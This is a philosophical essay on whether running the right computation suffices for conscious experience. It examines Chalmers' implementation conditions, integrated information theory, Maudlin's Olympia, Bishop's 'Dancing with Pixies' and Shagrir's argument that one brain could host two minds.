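Chalmers thinks a computer simulating a brain can have the brain's causal topology. When a computer runs a program, voltages in one circuit cause voltages in another. If the computer has a memory element for each neuron, these elements can affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons.

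Suppose a program runs the XOR automaton by keeping its two components at two memory addresses and updating the first before the second. Starting from 01, it sets the first to 1, then computes the second from that new value, gets 1 XOR 1 = 0, and ends in 10 instead of 11. So the program has to save the old values before it changes anything, and we should read the automaton's state off the two addresses only at the end of each round. The machine then seems to meet Chalmers' conditions. The addresses are in distinct places, they can hold any combination of values, and if someone had changed one of the values between rounds, the next round would have gone as the automaton requires.

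One might object that the addresses don't affect each other directly, because every influence passes through the processor. Chalmers answers with another gradual replacement. We first replace each neuron with a tiny demon that does the same work. Then we merge neighboring demons until only one is left, which maintains all the causal relations among marks on paper. He argues that the experiences should survive each step for the same reasons as before, and that they belong to the whole system and not to the demon. The processor has the same role as the demon. This reply is no stronger than the dancing qualia argument, which it applies to a larger change than swapping neurons for chips.

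Virtual memory causes a different problem, because a stored value can move while a pointer records its current place. Here is how that might go for the XOR automaton:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Pointers | Formal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0 | 1 | empty | 1 and 2 | 01 |
| After the second value moves | 0 | empty | 1 | 1 and 3 | 01 |
| After the next update | 1 | empty | 1 | 1 and 3 | 11 |

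No cell holds the second component throughout, so the component has no region of its own. But it would be very odd if moving a number to another chip could stop a pain.

Chalmers' two-stage definition deals with this. The larger CSA's components are the three cells and the two pointers, each with a fixed region. The mathematical relation gives each component of the XOR automaton the value in the cell that its pointer indicates.

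Chalmers doesn't say which relations are suitable, but not all of them can be. If any function of the larger CSA's total state could define a component of the smaller one, the argument that collapsed CSAs into FSAs would work again at the second stage. Following a pointer seems acceptable because one short rule covers every component and every state, whereas the labels on the growing memory come from a list that somebody had to make by running the automaton. So the two-stage definition probably needs the same kind of complexity limit as the maps from neural networks to algorithms.

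### Integrated information theory

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) ties experience to the causal powers that a system's physical parts have together, beyond those they have separately. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay et al., 2024) applies IIT to computers. As Kanai and Ma describe the result in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a stored-program computer can be fully equivalent to another system of logic elements in function but, according to IIT, not in experience.

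Causal organization matters in IIT too, so its supporters could allow that chips wired like neurons would preserve experience. They disagree with Chalmers about which organization counts. Chalmers counts the causal relations among the values in memory, while an IIT analysis begins with the hardware elements, and the same hardware could simulate either a brain or a storm.

Kanai and Ma question two steps in this reasoning. First, they see no reason why a unit has to be a single hardware element, since a combination of several might better capture the machine's own organization. Second, they question IIT's exclusion postulate, under which a system has experience only at the one level of description where its causal powers are most integrated. Without that postulate, a simulated brain could have experiences at the level of the simulation, regardless of whether the underlying hardware had any.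 Kanai and Ma claim only that the conclusion about simulations depends on exclusion, not that exclusion is false.

A supporter of IIT also has to say what happens to the person's experiences as the demons merge. If the person has experiences at the start and the final system has none, the experiences must disappear along the way while the reports stay the same. Chalmers finds this consequence incredible, though the doubts about noticing apply here too.

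### Kanai and Ma's realization relation

Kanai and Ma try to define exactly what a simulation would have to share with a brain. They call the relation *intrinsic causal-computational realization*. A machine M realizes a brain B if we can match their states, inputs, interventions and readouts one to one, so that

h(Δ_B(s, a)) = Δ_M(h(s), h(a))

Here s is a state of the brain, a is an input or an intervention on some inner part, Δ gives the next state, and h maps each item to its counterpart in the machine. The readouts, which measure both inner parts and behavior, must also match over time. The groups of physical states that we count as single states must make a causal difference to how the system develops and how it responds when someone disturbs it.

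They illustrate the relation with a device that has two inner variables, x and y, and an input u:

new x = old y  
new y = old x XOR u

The output is x. Three machines can produce the same outputs for every series of inputs up to a chosen length, but they differ in what happens if we try to hold y at 0 for three steps:

| Machine | Where y is | How to hold y at 0 for three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two registers that update each other | One register | Hold that register |
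| An "unfolded" circuit with new parts for every step | A different part at each step | Hold three separate parts |
| A lookup table of outputs | Nowhere | There is nothing to hold |

Only the first machine realizes the device. This criterion improves on any test of behavior, and it excludes lookup tables without relying on what an observer finds natural.

But the reason for excluding the unfolded circuit could also exclude a computer with virtual memory. If y moves from one cell to another, no single cell is y for the whole run, and anyone holding y fixed directly in the hardware would have to hold several cells in turn. The computer does seem relevantly different, because its own pointers direct a write to y's virtual address to the right cell, and no mechanism in the unfolded circuit does this. If the states have to be the system's own, that is a good reason to count y as one component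 in the computer and not in the circuit. Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary stored-program computer could realize a brain, since that depends on how its hardware and its virtual machine are organized.

Kanai and Ma prove that if experience depends only on intrinsic causal-computational organization, then a machine that realizes a brain has the same experiences. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The proof is useful mainly because critics must then name the structure that a simulation lacks. If metabolism matters, for example, it belongs in the description of the brain, and a machine with no counterpart to it does not realize that brain. No real machine will match a brain exactly, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version, which assumes that small differences in organization make only small differences to experience.

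They also acknowledge that a system can have several intrinsic groupings of states, some coarser than others, and that they have no rule for choosing one. The choice determines whether the growing memory matches the XOR automaton. If we treat every string on its rolls as a separate state, the memory has far more states than the automaton and can't match it one to one, but if we group the strings by label, it has the right number of states and makes the right transitions. So the relation excludes the growing memory only if those groups are not intrinsic to it. The obvious reason to think they aren't is that strings with the same label have no shared effect, which brings us back to Chalmers' unfinished proposal for a uniform causal mechanism.

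## Can experience depend on what a system would have done?

Chalmers excludes Putnam's rock by requiring a system to satisfy strong conditionals, most of which describe transitions that never happen. During five minutes of toothache, a brain makes only a tiny fraction of the transitions in its automaton. On Chalmers' definition, whether the brain implements the automaton also depends on all the other transitions, including those it would have made if the phone had rung.

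It is easy to accept that an ability depends on what someone would do. Someone sitting silently can speak French because of what they would say if asked a question in French. But a toothache is an event, and it seems to depend on what is happening in the head at the time. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes the objection that what a system computes depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. It classes this as an objection to computational functionalism that leaves conscious computers possible, since a computer might be conscious because of what its hardware is physically doing.

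It also repeats the philosopher Colin Klein's point that anesthetics presumably work by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This fits the objection but is weak evidence. Nobody has disabled only the silent neurons to see what happens, and the experiment would tell us little because the patient would do and say the same things either way.

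In 1996 Chalmers wrote that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he did without being a cognitive system, because cognition requires being able to function in more than one way. His claim was about cognition, but he acknowledged in a note that Tim Maudlin had questioned whether what a system could have done matters to conscious experience, and said that Maudlin's argument needed "an in-depth treatment in its own right."

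### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that three claims cannot all be true:

1. For some program and some starting tape, any machine that runs the program on that tape has a certain experience, such as a toothache, while it does so.
2. Nothing has that experience unless it is performing a nontrivial computation.
3. Two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity during a period have the same experiences during that period.

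The first claim is computational sufficiency. The second is included because computation would hardly be essential to experience if something with no interesting computational structure could have a toothache. Maudlin needs only a modest consequence of the third, that we can't create or destroy an experience by placing an inert object near a system it never interacts with.

He doesn't rely on the thought that clockwork or water pipes are the wrong stuff for a mind. For all he knows, they could have toothaches. He asks instead how little a machine has to do in order to run the program, and he builds the laziest one he can:

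1. Start with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs the toothache program. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough is a 1 and an empty one is a 0.
2. Note which trough Klara visits at each step of the toothache run, and put the troughs in that order. If Klara returns to a trough, place a second one at the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that they fill and drain together.
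3. Replace Klara with an armature that travels once along the row. It carries a hose to fill the troughs that Klara filled, and it knocks open the drains of those that Klara emptied.
4. Put a float in each trough and latch it at the height the water will have when the armature arrives. The armature releases the latch as it passes.
5. Behind each trough, place a complete copy of Klara in the state Klara was in at that step. A wooden block between the gears keeps the copy still, and a chain joins the block to the float.
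6. If a trough holds the wrong amount of water, its float will move, pull out the block and start that copy, which carries on the program from there. Another chain stops the armature.

One more copy at the end of the row continues the program after the toothache. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia, after the mechanical woman in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*.

After the third step there is only the armature, which makes the same changes to the troughs whatever they contain. It runs no interesting program, so a defender of computation can agree that it has no toothache. Maudlin then adds the floats and the copies of Klara. He counts Olympia as being in a given state of the program if a running copy of Klara is in that state, or if the armature is over the corresponding trough. Olympia then does what the program requires whatever we put in the troughs, so the strong conditionals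 hold.

But during the toothache run, the floats and gears in the copies don't move, and the chains hang slack. The only activity is the armature moving along the row and the latches opening. The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the armature without the copies does not. Yet the physical activity is the same in both cases, so by the third claim they can't differ in experience.

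### A block that touches nothing

Removing so much machinery might physically affect the armature, so Maudlin also considers a much smaller change. We leave everything in place and hang a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy, without touching anything. If a float pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal.

| | Without the metal pieces | With the metal pieces |
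|---|---|---|
| The armature fills and drains the troughs | Yes | Yes |
| Any float or gear moves | No | No |
| If one trough had held something else | A copy would take over | The copy would jam |
| Olympia runs the program | Yes | No |

He also imagines the chains rusting over many runs, until they would snap if anything pulled them. If experience depends on running the program, the toothache stops once the chains are too weak to hold, though nothing about the run has changed.

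Maudlin uses a pinball machine to answer the objection that a difference in what *would* happen is itself a difference in the physical activity. If we remove pins the ball never comes near, the ball still follows the same path for the same reasons, though a different shot would now turn out differently. This seems right, because a physicist explaining the ball's path wouldn't mention the missing pins.

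A better reply is to give up the third claim. Adding a piece of metal is a physical change, and so is erasing an unused line of a program. We could say that experience depends on the complete physical state of a system, including the parts at rest. That is consistent, and Chalmers, who thinks laws of nature connect experience to organization, could say that under those laws experience depends partly on idle parts. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* notes that integrated information theory already makes experience depend on them. But it also reports that Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman want anyone who thinks experience depends on potential to explain how.

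Maudlin thinks the metal's influence would remain a mystery even without the third claim. He allows that a clockwork Klara might have to be as big as the solar system, which light takes hours to cross. If someone dropped a piece of metal into the far side of one copy, the toothache would apparently end before any physical influence from the metal could reach the armature.

Maudlin applies the same reasoning to brains. Suppose a person's neurons fire in exactly the same pattern on two occasions, but in between somebody cuts a synapse that played no part in either. Maudlin says the computational theorist has to allow that the person was conscious the first time and perhaps not the second. This case is less troubling than Olympia, where the metal pieces disable all the alternatives at once. The cut brain implements a slightly different automaton, and a defender of sufficiency can say that this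 one is enough for consciousness too. People lose synapses all the time, so any plausible theory has to allow for such losses.

### Deleting what a robot never does

Bishop argues for a similar conclusion by removing the alternatives one at a time. His first robot, R1, runs a program with the kind of organization Chalmers thinks is enough for experience. It looks at a red square for a fixed period and repeatedly reports the color. His second robot, R2, gets the same sequence of states from an arbitrary physical system under Putnam's mapping. If experience depends on strong conditionals, only R1 experiences red.

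Because the input is fixed in advance, we know which way the program will go at every branch. Suppose one instruction is "if the square is red, go to state 5, and if it is blue, go to state 9." If we know the square will be red, we can replace the instruction with "go to state 5" and the robot will still say "red." We can then replace the other branches one at a time, until none are left and the program follows a single fixed sequence of states.

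Bishop now asks what it is like to be the robots in between, as Chalmers did about gradual replacement. If R1 sees bright red and the last robot sees nothing, the experience must fade or disappear somewhere along the series. But neighboring robots differ only in the deletion of a sequence of states that neither ever enters. These deletions make no difference to a robot's run, and Bishop thinks the idea that they could make its experience fade is as incredible as the idea that Joe could be wrong about the red uniforms.

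But the two series differ slightly. Everyone in Chalmers' series has the same organization, so Joe is as rational as ever, which is why his mistake is so hard to accept. A robot with half its branches gone would call a blue square red, so it is less absurd for it to be wrong about its own experience or to have stopped making judgments. Bishop reports that Chalmers made a similar reply, objecting that R2 is no longer sensitive to its input and merely acts like a clockwork toy.

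Bishop answers with a hypothetical camera fault. R1 reads its image from a frame store, a memory that holds the latest picture. If the link from the camera breaks while the frame store holds an image of the red square, R1 will report red whatever is in front of it. But its program is unchanged and reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same, rather like a person's hallucination of red. Bishop concludes that losing sensitivity to input makes no difference to experience in itself.

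This shows only that sensitivity to the *outside world* doesn't matter. If someone changed the numbers in the frame store, R1 would still respond correctly. Chalmers had already made the same point about a person who is blind, deaf and paralyzed. The deletions remove sensitivity inside the program, which the broken camera leaves intact.

There are also two ways to delete an unused branch, and the argument needs both. We could erase state 9 and everything after it but leave the test for color. The robot would then crash if it saw blue, but on the actual run it still checks the color and does everything R1 did. Or we could erase the test as well, as Bishop does when he turns a branching transition into a simple one. The color then no longer helps cause state 5, so we have removed a cause that was operating.

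If we delete only in the first way, we get a robot that crashes when anything unexpected happens. It doesn't implement R1's automaton, yet it is hard to believe that R1 sees red and this robot doesn't, which is a problem for Chalmers' requirement. But the robot is still very different from a rock, because its parts affect one another just as R1's did. To make it more like a rock, we have to delete in the second way, and then neighboring robots no longer do the same things. Bishop extends the argument from robots to rocks by arguing that the hardware is irrelevant to which states a program goes through, so a counting machine or any other open system would do.

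Bishop's larger argument, which he named "Dancing with Pixies", is that if the right computation were enough for experience, experiences would be everywhere. He and Slawomir Nasuto restated it in 2026 in *From Maps to Metabolism*, which includes clouds, rivers and the economy among the things that would be conscious. They add that a theory that can't distinguish a conscious system from a rock has failed to explain consciousness. Their version starts from the premise that, under a suitable mapping, any physical system can count as implementing a given computation over a finite period. Chalmers rejects that premise, so the argument needs something like the deletions of 2002 to show that his conditions for implementation are too strict.

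### Was Olympia computing?

Eric Barnes accepts that experience can't depend on idle machinery but denies that Olympia runs the program. He argues in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. Olympia's armature would move along the same path whatever was in the troughs, unless something stopped it. If Olympia isn't computing, Maudlin's first claim doesn't imply that it has a toothache, and there is no contradiction.

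Barnes has identified something odd about Olympia, but the machine seems easy to rebuild to meet his condition. Suppose the armature halts at every trough until the float pushes it on. A rising float pushes it if the trough should be full, and a falling float pushes it if the trough should be empty. The water now actively causes every step. Yet the armature and floats together still work like a combination lock, which opens for one sequence and jams for the rest. The copies of Klara remain idle, but without them the machine would be only a lock and would not run the toothache program. Barnes could require more, for instance that the input cause each step in the way the program specifies, but then we need to know what that way is.

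Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, thinks instead that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. The distinction is useful because two runs of the same algorithm can involve very different events. If experience depends on those events, a defender of computational accounts should look for it in what a machine does when it runs a program, and having the right program installed would not be enough.

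Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to identify the relevant events. He agrees that experience depends on activity, and that computation seems to depend on structure, some of which is superfluous to the activity. He solves this by defining implementation in terms of dispositions, tendencies such as the fragility of a glass. On his account, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, so computation doesn't need the extra structure.

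Philosophers often point out that a glass packed in foam is still fragile, because the foam would stop it from breaking if we dropped it but doesn't remove its disposition to break. Perhaps the pieces of metal in Olympia are like the foam. Each gear would still have its own tendency to turn, and the metal would only block it. If experience depends on the dispositions of the material itself, hanging metal in the gaps won't start or stop a toothache.

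It is harder to see how this account assigns the right automaton to a brain. Countless automata match in everything that happens over five minutes but differ in what would have happened under other conditions. If only the changes during those minutes matter, something about those changes must determine which of these automata the brain was running. Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's attempt to tie experience to activity while avoiding panpsychism fails.

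### Recordings in place of parts

Chalmers could say that Olympia is the wrong kind of example, because he thinks minds depend on CSAs, which need many parts that cause one another's states. A replay like Olympia has the right states in the right order, but its parts don't cause one another to change.

Arnold Zuboff imagined someone cutting all the connections between a brain's neurons and attaching a cartridge to each neuron, which stimulates it at exactly the moments when the other neurons would have. The neurons could then be scattered across the universe and still fire in the same pattern. Maudlin agrees that this doesn't threaten a computational theory. With the cartridges in place, each neuron fires regardless of what the others do, so the scattered brain no longer implements the automaton.

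But we can restore the missing conditionals here too, as Maudlin did with the copies of Klara. In the two-circuit board that implements the XOR automaton, the left circuit copies the right one, and the right circuit goes high if the two were different. Suppose we disconnect the circuits and give each a player with a recording of its values on the run 01, 11, 10, 01. Each player also stores the value the other circuit should have at each step. If the other circuit has a different value, the old wiring takes over.

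Suppose somebody moves the right-hand player one step ahead, so that the left circuit is at step 2 of its recording and the right circuit is at step 3. The state is then 10, which should lead to 01. The left-hand player checks for a 1 on the right, but the right circuit is at 0, so the old wiring takes over and sets the left circuit to 0. The right-hand player checks for a 1 on the left, which is there, so it plays its next value, 1. The result is 01, as required. Every other combination also comes out right, because a recorded value is always correct when both circuits have the values they had on the run.

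This board satisfies the strong conditionals, its components are in distinct regions, and we can recombine them freely, which we couldn't do with the locked clocks. It also isn't impossibly large. At one step per millisecond, a five-minute recording of 86 billion neurons, each firing or not, has about 2.6 × 10^16 entries, or roughly three petabytes, which would fit in a data center. The backup for each neuron is only its old connections.

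Chalmers' definition also requires the old state to *cause* the new one. In the modified board, the recordings cause the new state and the wiring acts only if something goes wrong, so on a strict reading the board doesn't meet the definition. That seems right, but it means that the strong conditionals, even with free recombination, don't guarantee the causal interaction that Chalmers wanted from them.

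It is hard to say which parts of a system are contributing. Most neurons are silent at any given moment, and silence can matter. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* points out that a zero in a neural network's list of values carries information, as does an artificial neuron that doesn't fire. The left circuit of the original board goes low because the right one was low. Someone could argue in the same way that the motionless copies of Klara are contributing, since the armature keeps going only because none of them has started.

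### With or without the unused transitions

Klein (2019), in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, observes that Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on the triviality arguments being sound. Maudlin assumes that suitable counterfactual conditions are enough to block them. A defender of sufficiency therefore can't answer him by refuting Putnam, because the conditions that refute Putnam are the ones that make idle machinery matter.

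If implementation requires the unused transitions, then a piece of metal that touches nothing can end a toothache by blocking them. If it requires only the sequence of states that actually occurs, then Putnam's rock goes through the states of a brain with a toothache, and also those of a brain without one. Maudlin suggests a middle position, in which any relevant counterfactuals must be supported directly by the activity itself. He leaves open that a brain of silicon or water pipes could be conscious, because its parts would still act on one another in the brain's pattern.

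The versions of the XOR board make it possible to compare these requirements on the run that starts from 01:

| System | Every strong conditional holds | The right states occur | The parts cause one another's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board that would jam if it were ever in 00 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Players with the old wiring as backup | Yes | Yes | No |
| Players alone | No | Yes | No |
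| Rock with labels chosen afterwards | No | Yes | Depends on the labels |

The last column has the most plausible answers about experience. The original board and the one that would jam, which do exactly the same things on this run, get the same answer there, and the backup wiring makes no difference.

The rock is the difficult case because it can meet a standard that requires only that its parts act on one another and that their labels match the automaton's run. Suppose each step lasts long enough for heat to pass between any two regions of the rock. Region two then helps cause what happens next in region one, as the automaton requires. Neither region is ever in the same state twice, so we can label their states to fit the run.

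To exclude the rock, we must require that region one changed as it did *because* region two was in a state that counts as 1. In the original board, any voltage in the high range would have had the same effect on the other circuit. In the rock, we have no reason to think that other states labeled 1 would have had the same effect on region one. This requirement also depends on what would have happened, though only for the transitions that did occur.

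Some idle parts still matter on this middle position. Suppose the high range runs from 4 to 6 volts, the circuit is at 5, and we add a fuse that would blow at 5.5. The fuse never blows, but it is no longer true that any voltage in the range would have had the same effect. We can avoid this by narrowing the range to between 4.5 and 5.4 volts, but other idle parts may force us to narrow it again. If we narrow it to the exact voltages that occurred, no idle part matters, but there are also no other states left to compare, so the rock again counts as implementing the computation. A defender of this position needs to say how wide the range should be, and can't choose the width for convenience if it helps determine whether a system is in pain.

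## If one system implements several automata, how many minds does it have?

Even if a definition of implementation excluded every rock and recording, a brain would implement a great many CSAs, because we can describe all or part of it, neuron by neuron or area by area. Chalmers accepts this, since he denies that there is a canonical mapping from an object to *the* computation it performs. But if some CSAs are sufficient for having a mind, a single brain might implement two of them.

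### Two programs on one computer

Chalmers imagines a powerful future computer running two complex AI programs at once, each sufficient for a mind, and he would expect two minds to result. If one program is in a state sufficient for seeing red and the other in a state sufficient for seeing blue, the question of what the computer sees has no single answer. Chalmers therefore suggests assigning mental properties to a pair of a system and a CSA it implements. The computer paired with one program sees red, and the computer paired with the other sees blue.

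The proposal makes more sense as a way to record which of the computer's programs is responsible for which experience. Taken literally, it attributes experiences such as headaches to a pair that includes an abstract automaton, which may seem odd.

Chalmers uses the same idea to answer Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Chalmers replies that the room contains two CSAs, one implemented by the man's brain and the other by the marks on paper, because each pattern of marks would lead to the appropriate next one. The man's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't show that no mind in the room understands it.

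In both examples, the two automata have different physical parts. The programs occupy different memory addresses, so we could delete one and leave the other running. Two minds are harder to accept if they depend on the same voltages in the same wires at the same time.

### Shagrir's three-level gate

Shagrir describes a gate, P, whose two inputs and one output can each be low (under 2.5 volts), medium (2.5 to 5 volts) or high (5 to 10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. P is an AND gate if we count only high as 1, and an OR gate if we count both medium and high as 1.

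This differs from turning AND into OR by swapping the names 0 and 1, because here the two readings divide the voltages at different places. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that philosophers have often conflated these two phenomena. Shagrir's gate also differs from Putnam's rock, because each value corresponds to an unbroken range of voltages and all the strong conditionals hold on both readings.

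Now suppose a board has two circuits. At each step, the left circuit takes the old value of the right one, and the right circuit takes the output of P for the two old values. We start the left circuit high and the right one low:

| Step | Left | Right | State if only high is 1 | State if medium and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | low | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | low | medium | 00 | 01 |
| 2 | medium | medium | 00 | 11 |

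The board then stays as it is. The two automata it seems to implement, one with an AND rule and the other with an OR rule, are the same, because the values of a CSA are only labels. If we swap 0 and 1 in the last column, it becomes 01, 10, 00, and the OR rule becomes an AND rule. So the board implements one automaton that is in two different states at steps 0 and 1.

We can get two different automata by using another of Shagrir's gates, S, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if either is low, and medium otherwise. S is an AND gate on both readings. Suppose the left circuit now takes the output of S, while the right one still takes the output of P. If only high counts as 1, both circuits follow the AND rule, and the board has two resting states, 00 and 11. If medium also counts as 1, the right circuit follows the OR rule, and 01 is a resting state too. Swapping labels can't turn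 an automaton with two resting states into one with three. Shagrir's own example is a row of four gates, S, P, S, P, which performs four ANDs on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other.

If a brain implemented one automaton in two states at once, and that automaton was sufficient for a mind, the brain would have two minds of the same kind with different experiences. In Shagrir's example, one mind experiences a ball as red and the other experiences it as blue, and neither has to be aware of the other. If the brain implemented two different automata, it might have two quite different minds, or one mind and an equally complex automaton that wasn't sufficient for any experience.

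### How many levels would two minds need?

Shagrir suggests that we could build a system with two minds by making three-level versions of whatever gates a mind requires, but three levels don't seem to be enough. Suppose a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, receives a medium input. If only high counts as 1, the input is 0 and the output has to be high. If medium also counts as 1, the input is 1 and the output has to be low. The output can't be both, so a three-level gate can't be a NOT gate on both readings at once.

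Shagrir's own example of a gate that is XOR on one reading and NAND on the other fails for a similar reason. His gate outputs medium when both inputs are medium. On the reading where medium counts as 1, two inputs of 1 therefore give 1, but a NAND gate should give 0. An automaton for a brain would surely need something like NOT, since many neurons inhibit others.

The problem disappears if a signal can take four forms, and Shagrir does allow for gates with more levels. Suppose the signals are pulses that can be tall or short and also wide or narrow. A gate could process height by one rule and width by any other rule. One board could then do the computation of two, and the XOR automaton could be in state 01 by height and in state 10 by width.

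But this case resembles the computer with two programs, because we could change the heights of all the pulses without affecting their widths, just as we could delete one program and leave the other running. Two minds in one set of wires seem less strange if they depend on different features of the signals.

### Two minds in the same state

If we swap the labels as before, the first board is in the same state on both readings from step 2 onward. If that state were sufficient for a headache, would there be two headaches or one?

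Philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have one experience or two, and answers two. If there were only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. And if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already. On the one-experience view, nobody could then ever cause any pain, which is absurd.

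Bostrom next asks at what point one computer becomes two. He imagines slicing every wire of a computer lengthwise in four stages:

1. The wires are whole.
2. We imagine a plane running along the middle of each wire, which no current happens to cross.
3. We put a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. We move the two halves far apart.

Imagining a plane changes nothing, and moving the halves apart only separates what already worked independently. So the second experience must begin when the insulation is added. Before then, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed through the lower half instead. Afterwards, each half of the system could perform a different computation if it received different inputs.

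By this test, the board with tall and wide pulses contains two copies of the automaton even when they are in the same state, because either could have been in a different state without the other changing. The three-level board mostly passes too, since raising a medium voltage to high changes only one copy's value, and lowering it to low changes only the other's. But we can't change both values at once when the voltage is medium.

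### Shagrir's objections

Shagrir thinks these results count against computational sufficiency. *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds* (2012) gives three reasons, which concern knowledge, the dependence of minds on physics, and explanation.

If a person's speech muscles respond only to signals above 5 volts, only the mind on the "high" reading controls what the person says. The other mind might see a blue ball and try to say "blue" while the mouth says "red." Shagrir calls such minds deluded and epiphenomenal (having no effects). If they exist, it is also hard to say how any of us could know that we aren't one of them.

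Chalmers' account already allows for minds that control nothing, such as the mind of a person who is blind, deaf and paralyzed. The hidden mind also has some effects, because its states cause its own later states. The doubt that one might be a hidden mind seems no worse than the doubt that one might be a brain in a vat, and it may be slightly easier to answer. If a hidden mind received accurate information about the body, it would keep finding that the arm didn't move as it intended. Someone whose arm goes up whenever they decide to raise it therefore has some evidence that they are in control.

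The objection about physics concerns supervenience, the principle that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. The two minds have different experiences, but they share every voltage. Chalmers can reply that an exact physical copy of the brain would have the same two minds with the same experiences, which is all that supervenience requires. Shagrir also worries that the mental would no longer *depend* on the physical. But the two minds depend on different physical facts, one on which voltages are above 5 volts and the other on which are above 2.5.

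Computational sufficiency was supposed to provide a foundation for the science of the mind. The objection about explanation is that if a brain implements several automata that are each sufficient for a mind, finding one of them doesn't tell us that we have found the mind we set out to explain. Chalmers can reply that we choose the automaton that suits our purpose. To explain what a person says, we would use the one that controls the speech muscles. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, are similarly optimistic about scientific practice. They compare the problem to physics, where evidence can fit more than one theory, and argue that the methods scientists use to choose among physical theories also work here.

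This answer is good for a science of behavior but less satisfactory for a science of experience, because researchers test theories of experience mostly against people's reports, and a hidden mind never reports anything. A theory that predicted a second mind in someone's brain might be true, but it is hard to see how anyone could check.

### Would a stricter definition remove the second mind?

Shagrir argues that the leading alternatives to Chalmers' definition allow the same result. In 2001 Scheutz proposed that a physical theory, such as circuit theory, should fix how we group states. Each system then has a characteristic automaton that captures its whole causal structure under that grouping, and the system implements only automata that are no more complex than this one. The characteristic automaton for P is a three-valued gate. Anything that implements this gate also implements both AND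 and OR, so Scheutz's proposal rules out neither.

Shagrir rejects as ad hoc the further claim that only the characteristic automaton gives rise to a mind, because someone would then no longer have a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. It would be strange if a voltage level that didn't affect the rest of her brain could take away her mind.

Requirements on outputs also don't always single out one automaton. If an arm moves only when the signal is high, we could require 1 to mean movement, which excludes the reading on which medium counts as 1. But another arm could move slowly when the signal is medium and quickly when it is high. We then get one automaton if "movement" means only fast movement, and the other if it includes slow movement. We could specify the exact physics of the movement, but then a robot with metal arms could never have the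 same kind of mind as a human.

Piccinini suggests looking at how the system interacts with its surroundings, for instance through sensory receptors and muscle fibers. Shagrir answers with a dilemma. If the brain implements both automata, but only the one that interacts properly with the surroundings gives rise to a mind, then implementing the automaton isn't sufficient for a mind. If the surroundings are instead part of the automaton, then we can construct a larger system, including the surroundings, that implements two of these larger automata.

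Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that no interaction with the environment can select one computation. Two objects can interact both electrically and gravitationally, and each kind of interaction links different properties of the brain to different properties of its surroundings. We would need a reason to prefer one property of the surroundings over the others, and adding a further environment only raises the same question. Hemmo and Shenker conclude that physics can single out a computation only if experiences are identical with particular physical properties of the brain, and they accept that the computation is then secondary.

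Their proposal would stop the regress, but it doesn't obviously imply that the system has only one mind. A brain can have most of its voltages above 5 and most of them above 2.5, and these are both physical properties. If each were identical with a different experience, a brain with both properties would have both experiences. So an identity theorist also needs a reason to think that only one of the properties is an experience.

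### Minds inside minds

Two automata can also overlap when part of a system implements one and the whole system implements the other. Suppose the prefrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain involved in planning, implements an automaton sufficient for a mind, and the whole brain implements a larger automaton that is also sufficient for one. There would then be one mind inside another.

We don't know whether a prefrontal cortex could have experiences by itself, but there is better evidence about half a brain. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere, usually to treat severe epilepsy, and some patients live on as functioning, though impaired, people. In *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, Blackmon (2016) uses such cases to argue that if minds depend only on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains, a typical human brain hosts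 many minds at once. If the left hemisphere is enough for a mind after the operation, it was presumably enough before.

Before the operation, the left hemisphere received signals from the right one. We can treat those signals as inputs, and the left hemisphere then implements much the same automaton before and after the operation, but with different inputs. So it doesn't help a defender of CSAs very much to reply that the hemisphere behaved differently before the operation because it was receiving those signals.

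The number of minds could be enormous. People lose neurons all the time, so a brain missing one neuron would still be sufficient for a mind. An intact brain contains 86 billion parts like this, each consisting of everything except one neuron.

Chalmers' notion of *derivative implementation* lets us avoid counting some of the extra minds. A system implements an automaton derivatively if it does so only because something else does. A person's head and the room they are sitting in implement the same automata as their brain, but only because the brain does, so we don't have to count additional minds for the head and the room.

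The same notion helps with a puzzle about copies. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* argues that on standard functionalism, making a molecule-by-molecule copy of a person would result in three persons, or perhaps only one, when there should be two. One way to get a third is to treat each neuron and its counterpart in the copy as a single component. As long as the two brains stay in step, these pairs follow the same rules as individual neurons, but only because each brain follows them separately. The third implementation is therefore derivative.

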